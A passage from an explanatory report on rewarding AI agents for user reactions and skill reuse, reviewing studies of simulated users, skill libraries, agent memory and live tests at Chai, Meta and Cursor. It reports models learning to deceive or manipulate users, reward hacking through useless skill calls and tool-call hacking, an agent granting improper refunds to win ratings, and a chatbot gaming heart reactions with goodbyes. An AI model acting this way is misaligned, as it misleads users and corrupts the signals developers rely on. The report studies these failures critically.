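Critics of such experiments can object that the researchers built the result into the simulated users. Williams and colleagues accept part of this. They picked settings in which they expected harm, and they concede that a booking tool wouldn't always fail and that risky actions wouldn't reliably lead to good experiences. They reply that they wanted to show manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that, given the 2% result, it matters less whether most simulated users are realistic, because manipulation can emerge even if only a small minority reward harmful responses. Some people would plausibly reward them because they like agreement, rate a response before its consequences arrive, can't see what the agent did, or want to corrupt the model.

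This is a good defence of the claim that manipulation can emerge. But the simulation made the exploitable minority easier to learn from than a real one would be. Each simulated user rated every response, while most real users rate none. Each rating was the probability-weighted average of the scores the simulator might have given, so it had none of the randomness of a single person's click. With sparse and erratic reactions, training would need far more conversations to find a 2% minority, though a product with millions of users might supply them.

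Some evidence from real people supports the simulations. Liang and colleagues' participants rated misleading advice as highly as honest advice, as the researchers had expected from the simulated users. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions.

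El and Zou compared simulated and human choices. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Simulated customers preferred them 55.9% of the time. A match this close is partly luck, because the human figure has a margin of error of about three points either way. The participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy. The result suggests that simulated customers can predict which pitches people find attractive, but not whether people would catch false claims about products they know.

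The harms that training produces can depend on how the audience is simulated. El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again increased. But on average, disinformation in elections did not change, and unsafe encouragement on social media fell slightly. A developer who tests a reward on only one kind of simulated audience could therefore miss a harm that another kind would reveal.

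Simulated users are probably least realistic over longer periods. Williams and colleagues' main experiments lasted one or two exchanges, and when they tried conversations of up to ten, training was too unstable to produce more harm. Their simulated users also never came back after a missed flight or a lost restaurant table. Real users who had been deceived once might check the next booking themselves or leave the product, which would reduce the reward for lying. Others might come to depend on the chatbot and become easier to manipulate.

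## Experiments that reward the reuse of skills and memories

Experiments on reuse don't need real or simulated users, because the agent itself produces the rewarded event. Some agents keep a skill library, a collection of procedures they wrote for earlier tasks and can call again, such as a function that logs in to an app and finds a contact. Others keep a memory of past tasks, including what they did and how it turned out. When a new task arrives, a search program picks the stored items that best match it and adds them to the prompt.

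When programmers keep calling a function, that seems to be good evidence that it works, because they gain nothing from the call itself and drop functions that don't work. An agent rewarded for reuse does gain from the call itself. If every call earns the same reward, the agent's best policy can be to call a useless script forever, as in the earlier worked example. Researchers have therefore tried to reward only reuse that helps.

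### A bonus that depends on success

The bonus for successful reuse described earlier is part of SAGE, a training method by Wang, Yan and colleagues. They tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as Spotify and Gmail. Its 750 tasks are grouped into scenarios of three similar tasks. In one scenario, the agent first has to message any of the user's parents and siblings who have no account with the payment app Venmo, and then do the same for siblings and roommates. The agent works by writing code. If a step needs several operations, it writes a function for them and calls it. It saves the function to the library if it runs without an error, so the library can contain functions that run but do the wrong thing.

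In training, the agent does two tasks from the same scenario in a row, starting with an empty library. A program checks the result of each task and gives it a score from 0 to 1, *r*₁ for the first and *r*₂ for the second. The rewards are

R₁ = *r*₁ + S₁ × S₂ × U

R₂ = *r*₂ + S₂ × U.

S₁ and S₂ are 1 if the agent fully completes the first and second tasks, respectively, and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the agent uses a skill from the first task in the second. The agent therefore earns a bonus of 1 for writing a skill only if it later uses the skill and completes both tasks, and a bonus of 1 for using the skill only if it completes the second task.

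The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was bad at writing and using skills, so Wang, Yan and colleagues first trained it to imitate 1,129 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares SAGE with ordinary reinforcement learning on 168 test tasks. A scenario counts as complete only if the agent completes all three of its tasks.

| Training | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
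|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| Imitation, then SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

SAGE used 59% fewer tokens than the agent in the first row, a reduction highlighted in the paper's abstract. The library probably didn't cause this, because the agent that imitated Claude and then trained without a library used even fewer tokens. The gain of about nine points in completed scenarios is more convincing because it holds against both alternatives.

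Wang, Yan and colleagues also varied the reward. When they rewarded the agent only with *r*₁ and *r*₂, it completed 69.8% of tasks and 55.4% of scenarios. When they added a bonus for completing both tasks, whether or not the agent reused a skill, it completed 67.9% and 56.6%. The bonus for successful reuse thus gave the best results. It made the agent use skills more often, but the agent's success rate on tasks where it used a skill was about the same under all three rewards. Each result averages three test runs of a single trained model, so random variation in training could explain some of the differences.

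### When the skill makes no difference

Suppose a task succeeds 80% of the time with or without the skill. An agent that always calls the skill earns an expected bonus of 0.8 for the later task, although the call doesn't make success more likely.

The bonus can also reward the agent for calling a skill that harms its performance. Suppose *r*₂ is always 0 or 1, and calling the skill changes the success rate from 80% to *q*. The agent then earns an average of 2*q* with the call and 0.8 without it, so it earns more by calling the skill whenever *q* exceeds 40%, even if the skill nearly halves its success rate.

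The next table shows three imaginary skills, each of which the agent calls once in each of 100 tasks.

| Skill | Successes without it | Successes with it | Raw reuse count | Success-gated bonus | With-and-without difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Harmful | 80 | 60 | 100 | 60 | −20 |
| Useful for hard tasks | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 | +30 |

The raw count is the same for all three skills. The success-gated bonus is highest for the redundant skill and lowest for the useful one, because it mostly reflects how easy the tasks are. Of the three measures, only comparing runs of the same tasks with and without the skill available identifies the useful skill.

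SAGE compares attempts at the same task, so it doesn't weigh a skill for easy tasks against one for hard tasks. But some systems use similar scores to decide which skills to keep. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a version of one such system, AutoRefine. In this version, a skill's score is the success rate of tasks whose prompt included the skill, multiplied by the logarithm of 1 plus the number of those tasks. Every second round, the system deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that it has tried at least three times. The three skills in the table would score 3.7, 2.8 and 2.3, so the useful one would be deleted first. In the experiments, AutoRefine did better than a plain library of stored lessons in one of six settings, equally well in one and worse in four. It also wrote and retrieved skills differently, so the deletions may not have caused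 the worse results.

A with-and-without test needs about 900 runs with the skill and 900 without it to detect a rise in success from 80% to 85% at the usual statistical standards. Running this test for each of thousands of skills during training would be impractical, but testing the whole library after training is feasible.

### What the library added

Wang, Yan and colleagues ran such a test by giving the same agent an empty library. They repeated it at each stage of training.

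| Stage | Tasks completed, with / without skills | Scenarios completed, with / without | Steps, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.7% / 34.7% | 19.6% / 14.9% | 13.4 / 16.4 |
| After imitation | 55.2% / 54.8% | 41.7% / 39.9% | 11.4 / 13.5 |
| After SAGE | 72.0% / 71.4% | 60.7% / 54.8% | 12.1 / 16.0 |

With the library, the fully trained agent completed 0.6 percentage points more tasks, or about one task in 168, but about three more of the 56 scenarios. Its successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios, even though their total number barely changed. This could be because a good function helps with every task in a scenario, while a faulty one spoils several. The library also cut the number of steps by about a quarter. Counting only completed tasks would have missed this reduction and made the library seem nearly worthless.

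Most of SAGE's advantage in completed tasks seems to come from the training itself. Even with an empty library, the SAGE agent completed 71.4% of tasks, compared with 66.1% for an agent that had the same starting point but trained without skills. Practice in writing reusable functions may have helped, but SAGE also used a third more attempts per training step, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

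In the main test, the researchers made reuse easy by giving the agent skills only from the scenario it was working on. In practice, an agent has to find the right skill itself. When the search matched the task's wording to that of earlier tasks and retrieved their skills, the agent still completed 72.0% of tasks. When the search compared the task with the skills directly, the agent completed 66.3%, less than with no skills.

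A small experiment by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou shows how much a skill's content matters. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, one correct and one containing a wrong rule, and gave them to another model for 30 tasks. The second model succeeded on 23% of tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the faulty ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task, so the experiment is better evidence that good skills help than that bad ones hurt. If the model had called the faulty skills every time, a bonus for using skills in successful tasks would still have rewarded their use on a fifth of the tasks.

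### Rewards based only on the outcome

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, pay no bonus for reuse. Their agent searches the library, ranks the skills it finds, attempts the task with the top one and then writes a new skill based on what happened. All rewards come from the outcome *r*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent's search query and its actions during the task earn *r*. For each skill, the system keeps a running average *U* of outcomes, which it updates after every task for which it retrieved the skill:

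*U* ← (1 − α)*U* + α*r*,

where α sets how quickly old results lose weight. The agent earns more for its ranking the more closely it follows these averages. For writing a new skill, it earns *r* minus the highest *U* among the retrieved skills.

In the 80% example, calling a redundant skill now earns no extra reward, and neither does writing another one. If the best existing skill averages 0.8, the agent receives 0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure, for an average of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

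The running average still doesn't compare success with and without a skill. It also changes for skills that the system retrieved but the agent didn't choose, so a skill can get a high average just by matching easy tasks. If every skill in the library lowered success from 80% to 60%, the averages would settle near 0.6, which wouldn't show that the agent does better without skills. Another problem is that the reward for a new skill comes from the attempt that inspired it, before the agent has used the skill. Shi and colleagues say that the skill's effect on future tasks would be the ideal measure but isn't available at that point. SAGE does wait for a later task, but only one.

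With a 7-billion-parameter model, Skill1 nevertheless succeeded on 97.5% of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and 82.9% of purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. RetroAgent, the best earlier system with a memory of this kind, reached 94.9% and 82.3%, and the best method without one reached 90.8% and 72.8%. These systems differ in more than their libraries, so the gaps in their scores don't measure how much the skills contributed. But the results show that an agent can learn to use a skill library without a bonus for reuse.

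### Libraries that agents hardly used

Researchers sometimes infer that a library is useful because the system with one scores higher. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked this inference for two systems that solve math problems. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proved results that it can use in later proofs. TroVE writes Python programs and stores functions. Both had been reported to be more accurate than earlier methods.

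LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for its final, successful attempts. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE ended with 15 functions and reused two of them in correct solutions, a total of three times across 3,201 questions. One of the two tested whether a number is a perfect square, and the other tested whether it is prime.

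Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then prevented reuse. When they gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, it solved one fewer problem in a sample of 12. When they stopped TroVE from using stored functions but allowed it the same number of attempts at each question, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. They suggest that the original gains came from letting the systems correct their mistakes and choose the most common of several answers.

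A verbatim count could miss lemmas that the model copied with changes. In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) measured how much of each lemma appeared in a proof, in the same order. Lemmas from the prompt left clear traces in individual proofs, so the model did use them. But they were no more likely to leave traces in two different proofs than lemmas the model had never received, so the model was not reusing them.

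The follow-up also compared costs. On a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o solved 29.3%, and a simpler method with the same number of attempts solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much. At equal cost, LEGO-Prover's advantage nearly disappeared, as it solved 23.8%.

Neither system was trained with a reward for reuse. Such a reward would probably have increased the reuse counts, but it couldn't have made the problems more alike. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied for stored functions to help, because standard Python libraries already cover the parts they share. AppWorld's scenarios share more work that stored functions could handle, and a manager's weekly sales report is closer to those scenarios than to TroVE's questions.

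An agent can also call a tool without using the result, which is known as tool-call hacking. The risk is particularly relevant to research agents, which search the web and write answers with sources. If developers reward each search, the agent can search, ignore the results and write the answer it would have written anyway. Rewarding searches only when the answer is correct doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that already knows the answer to 80% of questions would still earn the reward on those. Developers could swap the search results for an unrelated page and check whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the agent is probably not relying on its searches.

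### Agents that copy stored mistakes

A memory of past tasks can lower an agent's performance if some of the stored answers are wrong. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one agent that answered questions about patient records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. Each agent began with a small set of examples, and the researchers varied what it could add to that set.

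| What the agent adds to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every task made two of the agents clearly worse than storing none. Filtering with a language model helped greatly with patient records but left the driving agent performing worse than it did with its starting memory. The strict check worked best for all three, but it needs the correct answers, which developers of a live product usually don't have.

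Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a stored task resembles the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. As the memory grows, the search finds closer matches, and the agent copies them more faithfully, mistakes included. If it stores a copied mistake, the next search can find two wrong examples instead of one. How often an agent retrieves a record therefore depends on how common that kind of task is, so a mistake that is retrieved often can look like a popular solution.

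When an agent stores general rules instead of examples, deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe how a wrong rule can shape an agent's actions, and how the agent then repeats the mistake in new rules it derives from the record of those actions. They propose keeping the records but writing new guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. In a direct comparison on ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively.

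Their evidence that mistakes return in new rules is weaker. They labelled a rule as suspect if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves. But this method compares different tasks, rather than the same tasks with and without the rule. The skill in the earlier table that raises success on hard tasks from 20% to 50% would count as suspect if the agent succeeded on 80% of its other tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou acknowledge this limitation and don't claim that suspect rules cause their descendants' faults.

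Checking each skill before storing it gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 reviewed new skills for the WebShop agent, the success rate with a library of stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved skills to the agent that normally discards its guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a skill can pass review and still be worse than the guidance it replaces.

### The refund that earned a high rating

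So far, success has meant passing a test that the agent couldn't influence, but in a product it may be measured by a customer's rating. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its earlier conversations and the ratings they received. They ran it for 100 rounds without changing its weights and tested it on ten new requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly began to handle many of the test requests improperly.

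The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It misread that rating as proof that the refund was right, and then granted more refunds to get high ratings. Shao and colleagues call such harmful changes misevolution.

If developers measured success by ratings, neither a success-gated bonus nor a with-and-without test would catch this. Each refund would earn a high rating and therefore a bonus, and the agent would get better ratings with the memory than without it. Developers would need a separate standard, such as whether the refund followed the company's rules.

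The simulation is a single case with few test requests, so it doesn't show how often one rating has this effect. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with past experiences in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent had memories of reassurance earning good feedback, and it told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models they tested behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with these memories and in none without them. This comparison isolates the effect of the memories, but the researchers chose experiences that would mislead the models. Telling the models to treat memories as references and to make their own decisions reduced the rate to 51.4%.

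Memory can also change behaviour on tasks that developers aren't measuring. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of fixing software bugs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. A reward for reusing strategies that fix bugs would not reflect this drop, because the bug reports contain no harmful requests.

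The tools that agents write for themselves carry a similar risk. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, it might write a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder, and later apply it to an archive built to place files outside that folder. Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent applied a sound tool without the necessary checks. A flawed tool can still unpack the files as the user asked, so it could earn the success-gated bonus while leaving the user's computer open to attack. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each tool before storing it and having a language model check it before each reuse, but they didn't test this.

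## Live product tests with real users

Companies can learn how real people respond to a model trained on user behaviour by releasing it, usually to a random share of their users at first. Simulated customers can't show this. Chai Research, Meta and Cursor have published results from such releases, and in each case the training raised the signal it rewarded. None of them separately measured whether users were better off.

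### Chai: longer chats and more returns

Irvine and colleagues used a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that was fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made their chatbots bland. The chatbot showed whichever of four drafts a small reward model scored highest (best-of-four selection). The reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, whether the user would not press the regenerate button, or whether a user who rated the response would give it at least two, three or four stars out of four.

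In tests that usually lasted twelve hours, selecting responses for continuation lengthened conversations by 51% compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. Selecting against retries lengthened them by 21%. The abstract gives a gain of up to 70%, but that figure isn't among the individual results. It may combine the 51% with a further 14% from drafting 16 responses instead of 4, which together come to about 71%. The paper also has an "X" in place of several numbers, so it reads like an unfinished draft.

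A longer test followed new users for thirty days. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| Reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Continues and doesn't retry | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. Irvine and colleagues give each retention figure a margin of about 4.5 points. If these margins are standard errors, the difference between the first two versions is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

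Their usual procedure would have missed this result, because they normally ran the thirty-day test only on versions that had beaten the previous record for conversation length, and the retry version wouldn't have qualified. It is unclear why selecting against retries helped retention, since it reduced retries no more than selecting for continuation did. Perhaps people press the retry button when a character says something nonsensical, and a few such responses are enough to make them delete the app.

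The star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars 84% of the time, so a reward model trained to predict four stars had little variation to learn from. Using it lengthened conversations by 1%, give or take 2.5 points, while using models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9% and 10%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad responses matters more than seeking the best ones.

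Conversation length was also hard to measure. Half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few enormous conversations can dominate the average, so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the average more stable, but it also means the average can fall when a conversation gets longer. If four conversations have 10 messages and a fifth has 90, the average is 26. If the fifth grows to 110 messages, it is excluded and the average falls to 10. The limit also excludes the conversations in which dependence on a chatbot would be most likely to show.

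None of these figures measures benefit to users. Chai sells entertainment, and people who choose to come back presumably enjoy it, so retention is some evidence of benefit. But retention would rise whether the chatbot cheered up lonely people or kept them from seeing their friends. Chai had already assigned users to versions at random, so it could have surveyed both groups after thirty days about their mood, their sleep and whether they were glad they had spent the time.

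*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Chai, concedes that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". It adds a measure of the time users spend on the app, which is another proxy. By both measures, a chatbot that chose at random among three small models for each response beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of better conversation. Speed may also have contributed, because GPT-3.5 needed about 20 times as much computation, and Irvine and colleagues had found that one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%.

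### Meta: hearts and goodbyes

Unlike Chai, which did not change its chatbot's model weights, Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant directly on predicted hearts. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version's training gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, and only the weight on hearts differed. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

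| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe responses in safety tests | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is well beyond what chance would explain, but the 9.7% rise is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the true interval is probably wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although many come from the same people.

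Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model and has no natural zero. The reward model learned from pairs of responses, so the difference between two scores predicts which response an annotator would prefer. If the predictions are accurate, a gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the original version's response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The loss at the higher weight is therefore real but moderate.

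The goodbyes came from users' habit of ending a chat with a heart. The user's decision to leave leads to both the heart and the farewell, so saying goodbye at any other moment doesn't produce a heart. During training, the policy wrote four drafts at a time and learned from the highest-scoring one, so training favoured drafts that ended the conversation.

In one example, a user greets the trained model, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, the version with the highest weight repeatedly says goodbye to a user who is typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

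Han and colleagues say that only the higher-weight version visibly gamed the reward, because only it repeated its goodbyes. The change looks more gradual in the table, where the lower-weight version had about a third of the higher-weight version's gain in hearts but more than 60% of its increase in goodbyes.

Goodbyes also can't account for most of the extra hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, a million responses from the original model would get about 1,000 hearts, and a million from the version with the highest weight would get 1,280. The second million would contain about 20,800 more goodbyes than the first. Even if those additional goodbyes were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, as in the training data, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts.

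Most of the gain probably came from tone. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may prefer this tone, in which case part of the increase is a real improvement for them. The goodbyes show that the policy also learned behavior that the reward model scored highly but that earned few actual hearts.

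### Why a correlation of 0.95 offered no protection

The reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions from live users. This figure is based on only ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but the true correlation was probably still at least 0.8.

None of those ten versions had trained directly on hearts, so nothing had pushed them towards saying goodbye. Suppose the reward model overrates every goodbye by the same amount and all ten versions say goodbye in about 0.7% of their responses. The error then raises all ten averages equally and doesn't affect the correlation. But a policy that trains on the score can raise its average by saying goodbye more often, so even a high correlation across the ten old versions couldn't have ruled out this problem.

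The reward model still predicted the direction of change in hearts. Its average score rose by 18% for the lower weight and 33% for the higher one, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. It overestimated both increases but ranked the three versions correctly. The larger problem was that hearts did not reliably indicate good answers, a link the correlation had never tested. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone. They recommend using it to approve new versions only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

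The link between hearts and retention, which was part of the reason for choosing hearts, may also have weakened. Training on hearts taught the model to close conversations, whereas Chai's continuation reward would encourage it to keep them going. Two signals can be correlated in the logs because satisfied users produce both, yet training on each can change a policy in opposite ways. The live test measured only hearts, so it doesn't show whether users of the trained versions came back more or less often.

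Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts toward the reward only when a response already has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye could then still earn reward at the end of a chat, but not in reply to a greeting. They haven't tested this, and it would depend on the helpfulness model giving unnecessary goodbyes a low score.

### Reward models that go out of date

Meta used hearts more cautiously in a later project. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which responses were more engaging. They also tried to predict several user signals, including hearts, but kept only two, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes. They used these to choose training examples, and say it is still an open question how to use such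 signals well in reinforcement learning.

The team tested each public version against the previous one for seven days, measuring breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. Seven of the eight versions improved on both, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

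Depth alone can be misleading. If half the users send 10 messages a week and half send 100, the average is 55. A version that drives away all the lighter users raises the average to 100, although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall, so it helps that the team reports both. Some of the gains came from new features rather than better conversation. Letting characters send pictures when users asked raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting characters decide when to send one contributed to a further 2.1%.

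Version 12 was the exception. In its live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The reward model had preferred its responses to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users, while most of the successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. On conversations from Meta's internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning and try to keep the win rate below 65%. The next three versions improved engagement again, but the limit is a rule of thumb based on one clear failure.

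Version 12 also used far more emojis, and the team later corrected this. Emojis alone probably don't explain the failure, because they had already become much more common in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%.

The project also shows that a reward model can become unreliable within weeks, even when developers are careful about how hard they train against it. The model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of the comparisons they made while chatting with characters in that month's batch. On the next three batches, from October to December, it agreed on 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. It did better, at 56% to 58%, when annotators compared responses to finished conversations. Adding the new data restored its accuracy each time.

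Depth was also 10.6% higher for a policy trained on prompts from the latest model's users than for one trained on prompts from users of older models. All these comparisons measure engagement, which Nie and colleagues name as their goal. They also tracked refusals, preachy answers and departures from a character's instructions, all of which became less common during the project. These are useful checks on the responses, but they don't show how spending more time with the characters affected users.

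### Cursor: when to stay silent

Jackson and colleagues train Cursor's Tab model on what programmers do with its suggestions, without a separate reward model that could go out of date. They collect new data after every update.

Jackson and colleagues wanted to interrupt programmers less often. One way is to train a second model to predict acceptance and hide suggestions that users are unlikely to accept. GitHub Copilot seems to have done this in 2022, with a small model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson's team wanted the Tab model itself to decide when to show a suggestion, since it already represents the code in detail.

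They did this by treating silence as one of the model's possible actions, with a reward of 0. The 25% threshold in their illustrative reward is one case of a general rule. If acceptance earns *a* and rejection costs *b*, showing a suggestion is worthwhile when its chance of acceptance exceeds

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

The model should always show a suggestion if rejections carry no penalty, but if the penalty for a rejection is three times the reward for an acceptance, it should show one only when it is at least 75% sure the user will accept it.

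Training uses the policy gradient, a formula that makes each action more or less probable in proportion to its reward. In the simple form Cursor gives, silence has a reward of 0, so it has no direct effect on the model. The model learns to stay silent because suggestions that programmers reject become less probable, and some of the probability they lose goes to silence.

The formula requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and gathers reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours. If the model starts to make unusual suggestions, the next batch of data shows whether programmers accept them. This prevents the error Meta's reward model made about goodbyes, when it rewarded the policy based on predicted reactions that users mostly didn't have. Fresh data doesn't help if programmers accept suggestions that aren't very useful to them.

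The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model makes 790 suggestions and programmers accept about 303, so the number they dismiss falls from 700 to about 487. This is a better result than that of the Copilot filter Mozannar and colleagues studied, which would have hidden a fifth of the suggestions programmers wanted.

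However, the figures don't show that the suggestions improved. If the old model had withheld 210 suggestions that programmers would have rejected, its acceptance rate would have risen by 27%. Better timing could therefore explain almost the whole gain, although a mixture of better timing and better suggestions could also explain it. Cursor's post doesn't explain how the company compared the two models, or whether programmers finished their work sooner.

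When the model stays silent, it doesn't find out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If it becomes almost certain to stay silent in some situation, it collects hardly any evidence that could change this behavior, even if programmers' needs have changed. The threshold can also stop the model from showing long suggestions that are unlikely to be right but would save a lot of work. A suggestion with a 20% chance of saving ten minutes may be worth a few seconds' reading, but under the simplified reward, showing it has a negative expected value. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size, which should reduce this problem.

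### A/B tests as a weak optimiser

A company can optimise for a signal without using it in training. If it tests each new version and keeps only those that raise retention, its product will drift towards whatever raises retention. This resembles evolution, where changes arise for many reasons but only some survive selection. It also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, since the company either keeps or discards each update.

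Developers already commonly use user signals to choose which models to release. GitHub releases new Copilot models only when live tests show a statistically significant improvement in measures such as the acceptance rate and the number of accepted characters that programmers keep. Han and colleagues propose blocking any version with a lower predicted rate of heart reactions from users than the current version. This would favor models that receive more hearts, even if the models were never trained on that signal.

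Each A/B test provides only one bit of information, the decision to release a version or drop it. Meta's eight public character models therefore received at most eight bits in this way, while Chai's reward model learned from 12 million labelled responses. Selection by A/B test is much weaker than training on the same signal, and it has probably had less influence on how models behave so far.

But the effects of weak selection add up. Suppose updates change retention at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, and that the tests measure this perfectly. Keeping only the updates that help raises retention by an average of 0.4% per test, or about 20% over 50 tests. Now suppose the updates also change how flattering the model is, although nobody trains for this or measures it, and that these changes have a correlation of 0.3 with the changes in retention. Flattery then rises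 by an average of 0.12 standard deviations per test, or six over 50 tests, where one standard deviation is the typical size of a single update's effect on flattery.

Real tests are noisy, which weakens the selection, but two things strengthen it. Updates aren't random, because developers often design them to raise the same measure that the test uses. Developers also learn more from a test than whether to release one version, which the count of one bit per test leaves out. Nie and colleagues used live tests to choose their training algorithm and to confirm that recent conversations made better prompts, and both lessons carried over to later models.

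Making a model more useful can raise retention, but it is difficult. A model can also keep users by agreeing with them, ending a complete answer with another question, or guessing when an honest "I don't know" might send them to a competitor. A tutor could teach less in each session so that students need more sessions. An A/B test on retention can't distinguish these changes from real improvements. OpenAI's tests of a 2025 GPT-4o update looked favourable even though the update made the model flattering.

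The same problem with choosing a measure arises in search. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a live test of AI-written search answers on the Chinese social network RedNote. People spent time reading more of the new model's answers. They also rephrased their searches less often, which the paper suggests is because one answer was enough. This is plausible, but as with Bing, both figures could also mean that people gave up or found the answers confusing. If the company keeps every version that moves these figures in the same direction, any mistake in interpreting them will affect every later version.

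Short tests can miss harms that appear later. Meta's seven-day tests would miss a character that people enjoy for a week and regret after two months, and Chai's twelve-hour tests favoured the reward that improved thirty-day retention least. Companies could keep a small random group of users on an old version for several months and compare them with everyone else. They could also compare the versions they released with those they dropped. If the released versions consistently flatter users more or admit ignorance less often, the tests are probably selecting for that behaviour, even if no single update made a noticeable difference.

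## Developers' reports of proxies that failed

Several companies have described how rewards failed in their own products, usually after fixing the problem. The most detailed account of live training concerns Composer, the coding agent in Cursor. Composer reads files, runs commands and changes code to carry out a whole request, while the Tab model suggests single edits.

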